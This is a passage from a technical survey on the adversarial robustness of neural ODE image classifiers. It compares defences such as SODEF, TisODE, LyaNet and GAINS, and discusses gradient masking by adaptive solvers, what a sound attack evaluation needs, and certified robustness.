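The current version of the study, from August 2025, adds the CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under the largest FGSM attack tried, or the second largest for MNIST. The model in the last row takes only its output layer from SODEF. In that layer, the weight vectors for different classes point in very different directions.

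| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.10 | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 0.06 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.006 | SVHN, clean | SVHN, 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 | 14.3 | 88.2 | 10.9 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 91.7 | 28.2 |
| Minimal correction | 97.7 | 61.9 | 88.4 | 44.0 | 76.2 | 47.3 | 92.2 | 53.3 |
| Minimal, diagonal only | 97.8 | 57.5 | 88.4 | 53.0 | 75.9 | 47.9 | 91.9 | 53.4 |
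| Identity shift | 91.0 | 56.2 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 75.1 | 43.3 | 91.6 | 48.2 |
| Gradient flow | 90.2 | 55.6 | 83.3 | 41.4 | 75.2 | 41.0 | 90.7 | 47.9 |
| SODEF output layer | 97.9 | 15.5 | 88.5 | 14.0 | 74.1 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 26.3 |

On MNIST, the minimal correction raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 62%, apparently without lowering accuracy on clean images. The strictly non-expansive gradient flow came within about 6 points of that under attack, but its accuracy on clean images was only 90%. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, non-expansion lowered clean accuracy by at most one point.

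Larger corrections were sometimes more robust. On FashionMNIST, the diagonal correction beat the unrestricted one by 9 points under the largest attack, and even the identity shift slightly outperformed the unrestricted correction.

In the rows for the minimal corrections, De Marinis and colleagues chose δ separately for each attack size, so the 97.7% and the 61.9% may come from different networks. Their approximation paper starts from a classifier with the same accuracies as the ordinary one here, and the δ that gave the highest accuracy there under the larger attack lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. The real loss of clean accuracy on MNIST is probably a point or two, which would still be worth accepting for the added robustness.

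De Marinis and colleagues also set the norm of the output layer to 1 in the corrected network. This may account for some of its robustness, since limiting the output layer changes how training can affect the margins. Such details seem to matter a great deal. Under FGSM of size 0.06 on MNIST, the gradient flow scored 35.7% in the 2024 study and 74.5% in this one. The gradient flow has the same guarantee in both studies, so the difference must come from the rest of the classifier or its training.

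The attacks are the weakest part of the evidence. De Marinis and colleagues used only FGSM and its l2 counterpart, which each take a single gradient step. In Zakwan and colleagues' experiments, switching from FGSM to PGD at size 0.03 lowered the penalised MNIST network's accuracy by just 2 points, but at size 0.10 PGD could improve on a single step by much more. The largest CIFAR-10 attack, 0.006, is also tiny, at about one and a half grey levels, a fifth of the common limit of 8. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published tests of these corrected networks under PGD or AutoAttack.

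### Work from 2026

The logarithmic norm describes the worst growth rate at any moment, so limiting it can rule out brief growth that never accumulates. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) instead penalises growth accumulated over the run, measured by the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. This exponent is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the flow stretches a small perturbation of a given input, divided by the running time. For the linear ODE whose matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), the exponent is about 1.3 at t = 1, while the logarithmic norm is 4.

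Their penalty applies at the training inputs and stops falling once the exponent is below 0.05, so it discourages expansion without requiring contraction. They tested it on two interlocking half-moons in the plane, using neural ODEs that ran until T = 10. When they penalised growth over the whole run, the trajectories became shorter but the classifier's decision regions hardly changed, because training had compensated by adjusting the weights of the output layer, which the penalty did not cover. This is the rescaling problem described in the section on margins, and here it arose in ordinary training.

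Penalising only the early part of the run worked better. In the first example, Kuehn and Wöhrer applied the penalty until t = 2, when most of the separation between the classes happens. The band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened, and the network still separated the classes. They describe this as better adversarial robustness and suggest that the band could make attacks easier to detect. A wider band means fewer confident mistakes, but it does not by itself move the boundary, so the perturbation needed to change the label may be no larger. The shorter penalty also takes less computation, since the amount grows with the square of the time penalised.

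Two other papers avoid generic penalties. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* (2026) constructs neural ODEs that are non-expansive in the l1 or l-infinity norm for any choice of parameters, so training needs neither a penalty nor a correction. The l-infinity version would suit defence against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026), on generative models, cites Zakwan and colleagues' penalty as related work but instead trains the dynamics to steer perturbed states back towards a chosen path.

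## Stable equilibria, and how the ODE solver can mislead an attack

The methods described so far limit how fast distances can grow. Another line of research began with the claim that neural ODEs resist perturbations without such a limit. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues studied the question in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (2019). In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019), Yan, Du and colleagues reported that plain neural ODEs were more robust than convolutional networks of similar size.

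Yan and colleagues took a small convolutional network, replaced its residual block with a neural ODE and solved the equation in ten Euler steps of 0.1. After training on clean images only, the neural ODE had 42.1% accuracy on MNIST under an FGSM attack of l-infinity size 0.3, compared with 24.0% for the convolutional network. These figures count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

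The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD for models trained partly on noisy images. ImgNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and TisODE is Yan and colleagues' improved version of the plain neural ODE.

| Dataset and l-infinity size | Convolutional | Plain neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
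| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImgNet10, 3/255 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

The plain neural ODE leads by a wide margin on the digits but by only about one point on ImgNet10, which has the largest and most varied images.

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) went further and claimed that even PGD can hardly beat neural ODEs on MNIST. In one series of its results, accuracy stays between 60.65% and 60.70% however large the attack becomes. A working attack should reduce accuracy more as it gets larger, so constant accuracy usually means the attack has failed to find a useful direction.

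### Trajectories that cannot cross

Yan and colleagues attribute their results to the uniqueness of solutions. Two trajectories of the exact equation never meet, so in one dimension a state that starts between two others stays between them. If the states 0.4 and 0.6 end at 2.0 and 2.3, a perturbed image that starts at 0.45 must end between 2.0 and 2.3.

This is only useful if the two neighbours end close together, which uniqueness does not ensure. For example, trajectories of dx/dt = 5x never cross, but the gap between any two of them grows by a factor of about 148 from t = 0 to t = 1.

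The ordering argument also fails in two or more dimensions, because trajectories can go around each other. Suppose each point circles the origin at a constant radius, with angular speed π at radius 1.1 and zero at radii 1 and 1.2. Three points start in a row at (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1.2, 0). At t = 1, the middle point is at (−1.1, 0), on the far side of the origin, while its neighbours have not moved. Their trajectories never cross, because each point stays at its own radius.

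Uniqueness also holds for every neural ODE with a smooth enough f, including very unstable ones, so it cannot explain why one network is more robust than another. Kang, Song and colleagues gave a simple counterexample in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). If f is zero everywhere, trajectories never cross, but the ODE returns its input unchanged and so gives no protection.

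The neural ODE's measured advantage may simply come from a difference in how much the two networks stretch distances, since the convolutional network takes one full residual step where the neural ODE takes ten small ones with shared weights. Yan and colleagues did not measure this stretching.

### The steady-state penalty in TisODE

TisODE, short for time-invariant steady neural ODE, makes two changes. It removes time from f, so the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x), and it adds a penalty on movement after the end of the run:

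‖ ∫ |f(x(t))| dt ‖, integrating from T to 2T

The absolute value applies to each component separately, and the training loss adds up the penalty over all images.

In the justification, the perturbed state lies on the clean image's own trajectory, at x(s) for some small s. Because f does not depend on time, this state ends at x(T + s) instead of x(T). The gap between the two end states is how far the clean trajectory would move between times T and T + s, which is small if the trajectory has almost stopped by time T.

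An attacker need not move the state along that one curve, though. Suppose dp/dt = −5p and dq/dt = 5q, with T = 1. The trajectory from (1, 0) moves towards the origin and has nearly stopped by t = 1, so its penalty is about 0.007. But a perturbation of 0.01 in q grows to about 1.5 in that time. The penalty is also zero for Kang and colleagues' example with f = 0.

TisODE's measured gains over the plain neural ODE are correspondingly small, between 0.2 and 2.7 points under PGD. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) still gives the original reasoning for the penalty.

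### SODEF: a stable point for each class

Kang and colleagues wanted the clean image's state to be close to a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium, so that the dynamics would pull a perturbed state back. In their network, SODEF, an ordinary deep network turns the image into a feature vector x(0). A small neural ODE then starts from x(0), and a linear layer computes the scores.

Write G for the Jacobian of f at x(0). SODEF has three conditions, which training should satisfy on average over the images:

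- f(x(0)) is close to zero, so the state hardly moves.
- Every diagonal entry of G is negative.
- Each diagonal entry is larger in size than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

Together, the conditions on G ensure that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. They actually ensure more than that. They are the l-infinity contraction test from the section on how contraction is checked, so distances between states near x(0) would shrink from the start, with C = 1. The training loss only encourages this:

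cross-entropy + ‖f(x(0))‖ + 0.05 exp(Σ G_ii) + 0.05 exp(Σ (Σ |G_ij| − |G_ii|))

The outer sums run over all rows i, and the inner sum runs over j ≠ i. The loss adds the rows together, so one strongly negative diagonal entry can offset several positive ones.

The output layer is fixed, and its weight vectors for different classes point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two of these vectors is −1/9. This should push the equilibria of different classes apart.

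Kang and colleagues prove that their own idea has a limit, because features that fill even a small open region cannot all be stable equilibria. A stable equilibrium attracts nearby points, but those points cannot move towards it if they are equilibria too. At best, each class has a few equilibria with other features nearby. Their existence proof uses f(x) = −β(x − x*), where x* is the equilibrium, and makes β small enough to keep f close to zero. But β is also the contraction rate. If features lie up to 1 away from x* and f must stay below 0.01 in magnitude, β is at most 0.01, and at least 95% of a perturbation remains at T = 5.

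With T = 5, SODEF had 45.3% accuracy on MNIST under PGD attacks of size 0.3, compared with 1.8% for TisODE. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 0.1, SODEF had 55.6% and TisODE 3.8%. The 0.1 apparently refers to normalised pixel values, so it is about five grey levels.

The CIFAR-10 attack was weak. According to the supplement by Kang and colleagues, PGD took 20 steps of size 0.1, as large as the whole budget, so each pixel could only jump between the middle and the two ends of its permitted range. Adversarial images built on a ResNet without an ODE reduced SODEF's accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.6% under direct attack, so the direct attack missed many adversarial images. Kang and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason.

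They also ran a transfer test with the opposite result. Direct PGD reduced the accuracy of a simplified SODEF with linear dynamics to 29.2%, while images transferred from two networks without an ODE reduced it only to 43.9% and 51.3%. Most of this version's robustness came from the fixed output layer. Under direct PGD, a ResNet with an ordinary output layer scored 2.6%, and one with the fixed layer but no ODE scored 20.5%. The fixed layer helped much less in De Marinis and colleagues' tests.

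### The right basin, and enough time

The set of starting points that converge to an equilibrium is its basin. Lyapunov stability guarantees that some neighbourhood of the equilibrium is safe, but not how large that neighbourhood is. To succeed, an attack only has to move the state into another class's basin.

The feature extractor makes this easier, because it comes before the ODE and has no limit on how much it amplifies a perturbation. If it maps an attacked image of a cat to the features of a dog, the ODE will pull the state towards the dog's equilibrium.

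Running the equation for longer does not help with this. In the earlier example dx/dt = x − x³, positive states go to 1 and negative states to −1. If the sign of x(T) determines the label, the boundary is at x = 0 for every T. An attack can shift the starting point of an image at 0.5 by up to 0.5 before the label changes, whether T is 1 or 10.

The gradient does change. At the starting point 0.5, a small perturbation shrinks to 65% of its size by T = 1 and to less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its size by T = 10. The function becomes almost flat inside each basin and very steep at the boundary. The adversarial examples stay where they were, but a gradient-based attack has only a tiny gradient to follow, and numerical errors can swamp it.

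SODEF's results for different values of T are consistent with this explanation. The table, also from the supplement, gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at an l2 perturbation size of 0.5. APGD is one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD, and Square is AutoAttack's gradient-free attack.

| T | Clean | APGD | Square | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1 | 3.5 | 74.0 | 0.1 |
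| 5 | 95.1 | 8.6 | 80.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 95.0 | 12.6 | 80.6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 94.9 | 73.1 | 81.3 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 82.8 |

Between T = 6 and T = 8, accuracy under APGD rises from 12.6% to 92.4%, while accuracy under Square barely changes. Real robustness should have raised both. At T = 10, Square, which uses no gradients, also lowers accuracy more than APGD, which has full access to them. Both are standard signs of gradient masking, so the 82.8% is weak evidence of robustness. At T = 5, the setting used in the PGD experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack is only 3.3%.

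On CIFAR-100 at T = 10, the four attacks in AutoAttack fooled the network on at most 6.3% of images in total when run separately, but on 9.0% when run together. Unless the runs used different images, at least one attack succeeded in the combined run on images where it had failed alone, so more runs might find more adversarial examples.

### LyaNet: convergence of the loss

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, apply stability to the classification loss instead of the state. Their state always starts at zero, and the image u enters through the equation:

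dx/dt = f(x, u, t), x(0) = 0

An attack on the image therefore changes the equation throughout the run and leaves the starting point alone.

Let V(x) be the cross-entropy loss that the network would have if it stopped at state x. The training penalty is

max(0, ∇V · f + κV)

The first term inside the penalty is the rate at which the loss changes along the trajectory. If the penalty is zero everywhere, the loss decays exponentially at a rate of at least κ, so at T = 1 it is at most e^(−κ) times its initial value. The penalty steers trajectories toward the correct answer, whereas contraction would also hold if every image converged to the wrong one.

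The robustness guarantee follows in a few steps. Let L bound how much the rate of change of V can shift per unit of l-infinity change in the image. For an attack of size ε, V then changes at a rate of at most −κV + Lε. Solving this up to T = 1 gives a final loss of at most

δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ))

where δ is the bound on the final loss without an attack. If the total is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half and the label is safe.

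For example, suppose ten classes start with equal scores, so the initial loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. With κ = 5, δ is about 0.016, and an attack of 8/255 is harmless if L is at most about 109. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues do not calculate L for their networks, and L includes the sensitivity of the whole ResNet-18 that processes the image for f. Raising κ would strengthen the guarantee if L stayed the same, but it also requires faster dynamics, which tends to raise L. The condition must also hold at the states that the attacked trajectory visits, but training only checks it at a random sample of states for the training images.

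Under ten-step PGD of l-infinity size 8/255, LyaNet scored 41.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.3% for the same architecture with normal training. The figures were 53.7% and 22.1% on FashionMNIST, but differed little on CIFAR-100, at 8.9% and 7.2%. These accuracies are converted from the paper's error rates. A second version, which checks the condition only along simulated trajectories, did not improve robustness to l-infinity attacks on any of the three datasets. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that its time steps were too coarse.

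These attacks also look weak. A normally trained ResNet-18 kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where such networks usually have almost no accuracy left. One caption describes the robustness results as "trained with PGD", which could explain this, but according to the text, LyaNet had no explicit training against attacks. Under l2 attacks with a budget of about 0.5, accuracy was 61.8% for LyaNet and 61.1% for the normal network. The only step size given is 2/255. If it also applied here, ten steps could move the image at most 0.08 from where the attack started, about a sixth of the budget.

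### ASODE: pulling the image itself back

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) proposes ASODE, which places the ODE before the classifier. The ODE's state is the image itself, and the ODE is meant to denoise an attacked image by moving it back to the clean one. An ordinary network then classifies the result. This avoids one of the drawbacks that Li and colleagues list for SODEF, its dependence on a fragile feature extractor.

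They want every clean image to be an asymptotically stable equilibrium. Their f may depend on time, so they also require f to change slowly, because exponential stability with time frozen at each moment then implies stability overall. The other conditions are like SODEF's, and the loss also rewards the ODE for returning randomly perturbed images to their originals.

Clean images cannot all be attracting equilibria. Li and colleagues assume that each clean image has a small neighbourhood of other clean images with the same label, since slightly changing a few pixels leaves an image clean. If all of these are equilibria, none of them can attract the others. Kang and colleagues had ruled out this situation a year earlier. At best, training can create attracting points at the training images, and a new clean image has no equilibrium of its own to return to.

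Stability requires negative diagonal entries in the Jacobian, but both stability terms in the printed loss use only the absolute values of these entries. Replacing f with −f would turn every attracting point into a repelling one and leave those terms unchanged. Only the reward for restoring perturbed images distinguishes f from −f.

ASODE scored 46.9% on MNIST under PGD of size 0.3, and 57.4% on CIFAR-10 at a stated size of 0.031. Both scores are less than two points above SODEF's. The CIFAR-10 figures for SODEF match those in Kang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, but that paper gives the attack size as 0.1, so the CIFAR-10 comparison may involve two different attacks. The main experiments include only FGSM and PGD.

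### SONet and SOBlock

The clearest evidence about gradient masking comes from a group that first believed it had found a strong defence. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, which reached formal publication in 2022, built a block with two coupled states:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Apart from the damping γ, the combined weight matrix is skew-symmetric, as in Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric network. The block's output is the final value of z. SONet uses these blocks throughout, while SOBlock is a ten-layer ResNet with one such block in place of its first layer.

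Huang and colleagues trained both networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared them with a ResNet trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an l-infinity size of 0.031, for the wider of two versions of each network.

| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
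| None | 89.4 | 91.6 | 76.3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.6 | 62.4 | 45.2 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 |
| CW | 11.2 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| SPSA | 15.1 | 11.7 | 66.0 |

After 20 steps of PGD, SOBlock seems to beat adversarial training by 17 points while being 15 points more accurate on clean images. Many papers would have ended their testing there, but the CW attack reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero.

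SPSA, with 20 iterations and 32 samples per iteration, was a weak attack and did less damage to the TRADES network than PGD did. Yet it did far more damage to SOBlock than 1,000 steps of PGD with full gradients, so there were many adversarial images that PGD could not find.

### A gap in the stability proof

Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that the block is Lyapunov stable for any weights if γ is positive and σ is strictly increasing. They correctly show that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, and conclude from this that the norm of the combined state never grows. That conclusion does not follow, because a norm can grow at a given moment even when all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

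A small case is enough to check. Take W = 1, σ = tanh and a tiny γ, at the state x = 1, z = 2. Then dx/dt is about −tanh 2 = −0.96, and dz/dt is about tanh 1 = 0.76. Half the squared norm changes at the rate

x (dx/dt) + z (dz/dt) ≈ −0.96 + 1.52 = 0.56

The norm is therefore growing. With γ = 0.01 the rate is still about 0.54.

Even a correct bound on the norm would not be enough, because robustness depends on the distance between two trajectories.

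The experiments set γ to 0, which the theorem excludes. With W = 1, the block becomes the planar equation that Galimberti and colleagues used as a counterexample, in which neighbouring trajectories slowly drift to opposite sides of the origin. The drift takes far longer than a typical run, so it does not explain why the attacks succeeded, but the counterexample does mean that the theorem cannot explain the apparent robustness.

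### Why the solver matters

Huang and colleagues next put the block into a wider network and varied the solver. Each row in the table is a separately trained network, attacked with l-infinity PGD on CIFAR-10. DOPRI5, the solver used for the earlier results, is a Runge-Kutta method with adaptive steps, and RK4 is one with fixed steps.

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
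|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed | 94.4 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | RK4, fixed | 92.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2 | 71.2 | 63.2 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3 | 63.9 | 46.2 |
| Plain neural ODE | Euler, fixed | 87.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain neural ODE | RK4, fixed | 87.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4 | 42.7 | 13.1 |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.5 | 36.2 | 7.8 |

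SOBlock also had between 57% and 68% accuracy under 20-step PGD with two other adaptive solvers. Every fixed-step network failed completely, with or without the skew-symmetric design.

A solver such as DOPRI5 can have this effect through the way it chooses its steps. At each step it computes two estimates of the new state, one more accurate than the other, and treats their difference as the error. If the error is within the tolerance, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it tries again with a shorter one. To get the next step length, it multiplies the current one by roughly (tolerance/error)^(1/5), with a safety factor and limits on how fast the length may change.

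The step lengths thus depend on the image. Huang and colleagues recorded them during an attack on a plain neural ODE. With a tolerance of 0.1, the solver took two steps, and the first ended at time 0.262 in the first attack iteration and at 0.244 in the thousandth. With a tolerance of 0.001, the attack eventually made the solver take an extra step.

A small example shows what this can do to a gradient. Solve dx/dt = −x up to T = 1 with two Euler steps of lengths h and 1 − h. The result is x(0) h(1 − h), which for h = 0.262 is about 0.193 x(0). If the gradient calculation treats h as fixed, the slope is 0.193. But suppose that h falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in x(0). At x(0) = 1, the true slope of the computed result is then

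0.193 − 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.262) ≈ −0.045

The attack would move in the wrong direction. The output can also jump when the number of solver steps changes, and the gradient does not account for this jump. The adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues used to save memory, creates a related mismatch. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, which has its own numerical errors.

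An accurate solver gives nearly the same answer for any reasonable choice of steps, so these effects should shrink with the tolerance. Huang and colleagues' results support this only in part. Lowering DOPRI5's tolerance a hundredfold reduced SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 7 points, though one might have expected it to fall to nearly zero. With the other adaptive solvers, accuracy did not fall steadily with the tolerance.

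The CW result also complicates the explanation, because CW found an adversarial image for every test image using gradients through the same adaptive solver. Those gradients must have contained plenty of useful information. The difference may lie in the loss. PGD follows the cross-entropy, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident, so even small solver errors can change its direction. CW follows the difference between class scores, which does not flatten out in this way. Small gradients alone cannot have stopped PGD, since it broke every fixed-step network, but small gradients combined with solver errors would fit both results.

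A cleaner experiment would train one network and change only the solver the attacker uses. Training a new network for each solver makes it unclear whether the solver changed the attack or the network. The fixed-step solvers also used a step of 1, which is very coarse for Euler's method.

Adaptive steps cannot explain all the robustness claims. Yan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, so their moderate advantage over convolutional networks must have another cause. Kang and colleagues tested SODEF with five solvers, including Euler with fixed steps of 0.05, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM stayed between 68% and 71%. That rules out adaptive steps as the main reason for SODEF's FGSM result, but the flat regions that appear when T is large could still explain it.

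### Solver tolerance as a defence

Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues used the tolerance deliberately in three papers from 2021 and 2022, which De Marinis and colleagues and *Contractivity of neural ODEs* cite. One paper tunes the tolerance to improve robustness, another randomises it, and the third applies the tuning to image forensics.

A looser tolerance could make the classifier more robust if the coarser solution happens to be less sensitive to the image. But Huang and colleagues' results show that it can also raise accuracy under PGD by making the gradients worse. Testing with PGD alone cannot distinguish the two effects.

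Randomising the solver's tolerance hinders the attacker in a different way, because the network that classifies the image differs slightly from the one the attacker examined. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random tolerances and looking for a perturbation that works for most of them. Since the solver approximates the solution to the same equation at every tolerance, an image that fools the network when the equation is solved accurately will probably also fool it at most other tolerances.

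### What a sound test needs

Most importantly, the attacker's gradient must be that of the function the computer actually evaluates. With fixed solver steps, backpropagation gives this gradient exactly. If the network uses an adaptive solver, a tester can build a copy with many small fixed steps, attack the copy and feed the resulting images to the original. The tester can also check the gradient by comparing it with the effect of small changes to the image.

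Correct gradients can still be too small to follow, as in the example with two basins. A test should therefore include:

- an attack on score differences, such as CW, besides one on the cross-entropy
- an attack without gradients, such as SPSA or Square, with a generous number of queries
- images transferred from similar networks, including one without the ODE
- larger budgets and more steps, to check that accuracy falls towards zero

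AutoAttack addresses much of this problem because it includes Square and a version of PGD based on score differences. It can still overestimate robustness. For SODEF at T = 10, three of its four attacks relied on gradients that had become nearly useless, so the result depended mainly on Square.

The plain neural ODE and TisODE fail this kind of test. When Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with l2 perturbations of size 0.5, the plain neural ODE kept 1.3% accuracy and TisODE kept 4.1%. The same image classifier without an ODE kept 0%. SONet and SOBlock failed against CW and SPSA in Huang and colleagues' own paper.

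SODEF's case is less settled. Its best result that doesn't depend on a long running time comes from adding it, with T = 5, to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with TRADES. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.7% to 57.8% at an l-infinity size of 8/255. However, the three gradient-based attacks became 10 to 29 points less effective, compared with only 3 points for Square, which went from the weakest of the four attacks to the strongest. Some of the 4-point gain may therefore be due to masking too. An easy check would be to attack the original TRADES network and test the version with SODEF on the resulting images.

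The LyaNet and ASODE papers report neither AutoAttack nor gradient-free attacks in their main experiments, so their robustness figures are loose upper bounds. Zakwan and colleagues' 2025 network passed a transfer test but still needs testing with a gradient-free attack and an attack on score differences.

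## Certified robustness, and the comparison with discrete networks

Some robustness certificates for neural ODEs cover the exact solution of the equation, and others cover the numerical solution that the solver computes. Only the second kind applies directly to the program that labels the images.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from certification. A verifier takes an image and a radius and tries to prove that the label does not change within that radius. Doing this without ever answering "unknown" is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Certification only has to return some radius within which the label does not change. Both establish only that the label is stable, so a wrong label can also be verified or certified.

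### A global Lipschitz bound

The margin certificate, M/(√2 L), is the robustness proof that requires the least computation. For a neural ODE, the constant L comes from the norms of the input and output layers and the worst-case logarithmic norm of the dynamics. Once L is known, certifying an image takes a single run of the network.

A bound from the logarithmic norm covers the exact flow. To extend it to the solver's output, suppose that the computed end state is within a distance e of the exact one for every permitted image. Two computed end states can then be farther apart than the exact ones by up to 2e. With an output layer W and a margin M taken from the computed scores, the label is safe at radius ε if

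M > √2 (Lε + 2e‖W‖)

The solver's tolerance can't be used as e, because it limits an estimate of the error in each step, not the total error. With fixed Euler steps, it is easier to ignore the differential equation and multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers.

The closest published figures are for monotone equilibrium networks (MonDEQs), which are implicit networks whose state is the equilibrium of a stable equation. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) lists certified accuracies on MNIST of 83.1% at an l2 radius of 0.1 and 50.6% at 0.2 for a MonDEQ with a global Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, the network's certified accuracy was below 7.4% at a radius of 0.141, although its accuracy under attack was 50.5%. The paper comes from a different group than the one that tested SONet.

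### Bounds carried through the solver

*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents GAINS, a method that follows a whole region of images through the solver and computes bounds on every component of the state after each step. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the final bounds, the network classifies every image in the region correctly.

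Intervals are the simplest bounds, but they can miss contraction completely. For example, an Euler step of 0.5 on dx/dt = −x computes x − 0.5x, so if x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the true result lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives 0.35 to 0.65, which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval, although the true range has halved. After ten steps the computed interval would be about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range would have shrunk by a factor of about a thousand.

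Linear bounds avoid this by writing each limit as a linear function of the earlier values, so x − 0.5x simplifies to 0.5x before any numbers are substituted. They still lose precision at the activation functions. GAINS computes both kinds of bound and uses whichever is tighter.

An adaptive solver causes a further problem, because its step sizes depend on the image. Even a tiny region of images can produce infinitely many sequences of steps. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore change the solver so that it can only multiply or divide its step size by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 and a method of order 5, the rule depends on the estimated error as a share of the tolerance:

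- at most 1/32: accept the step and double the next one
- between 1/32 and 1: accept the step and keep its length
- above 1: reject the step and try again with half the length

The threshold is 1/32 because doubling the step size multiplies the error by about 2⁵ = 32. The restricted solver always takes steps at least half as long as an ordinary adaptive solver would, so it needs at most about twice as many steps, provided the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of 2 at once.

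If the possible errors for a region fall on both sides of a threshold, GAINS follows both branches. The number of branches could grow exponentially with the running time, but many of them reach the same time with the same step size. For example, a solver that starts with a step of 1/2 can accept it, or reject it, take two steps of 1/4 and then double its step size. Either way, it reaches time 1/2 with a step size of 1/2. GAINS merges such branches and keeps bounds that enclose them all, which reduces the number of steps to analyse from exponential to roughly quadratic in the running time.

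The resulting proof covers the solver's output, apart from rounding errors, if the deployed network uses the restricted solver. Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver's step sizes instead of the label. An l-infinity change of 0.1 altered the sequence of steps for 98.9% of MNIST images in a normally trained network, and for 65% to 73% in networks trained with GAINS.

High certified accuracy requires suitable training as well as a good proof technique. At an l-infinity radius of 0.10 on MNIST, an adversarially trained neural ODE kept 95.4% accuracy under attack, but GAINS could certify none of the test images. Training that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss raised certified accuracy to 89.0%, but clean accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 99.2% for adversarial training. Training for a larger radius gave 79.7% certified accuracy at 0.20 and 91.8% clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST,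 the best certified accuracies were 62.5% at 0.10 and 55.0% at 0.15. All figures are averages over three training runs and use the first 1,000 test images.

### Regions that a trajectory cannot leave

FI-ODE does not follow trajectories. It extends LyaNet, so the image enters through f and the initial state is the same for every image. The state is a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. All classes are equally likely at the start, so the lead of the correct class, its probability minus the highest other probability, is zero at time 0.

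Suppose the correct class's lead increases at every state where it is zero. A lead that starts at zero then becomes positive immediately, and a positive lead can never fall to zero, because it would have to decrease through a state where it must increase. The region where the correct class leads is therefore forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. We can prove this without solving the equation by checking f only at the tied states on the region's boundary.

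Perturbing the image changes f, but FI-ODE's orthogonal layers limit f's Lipschitz constant with respect to the image to 1, so a perturbation of l2 size ε changes the lead's growth rate by at most √2 ε. For ε = 0.141, the lead therefore has to grow at a rate of at least 0.2 at every tied state for the clean image. Huang and colleagues check this on a grid of tied states and use the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state to cover the gaps between grid points.

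The grid becomes too large to handle as the number of classes rises. With a spacing of 1/10, it contains 92,378 probability lists for ten classes and about 4 × 10¹³ for 100. The tied states are only some of these, but their number grows similarly. This may be why the classification experiments stop at ten classes.

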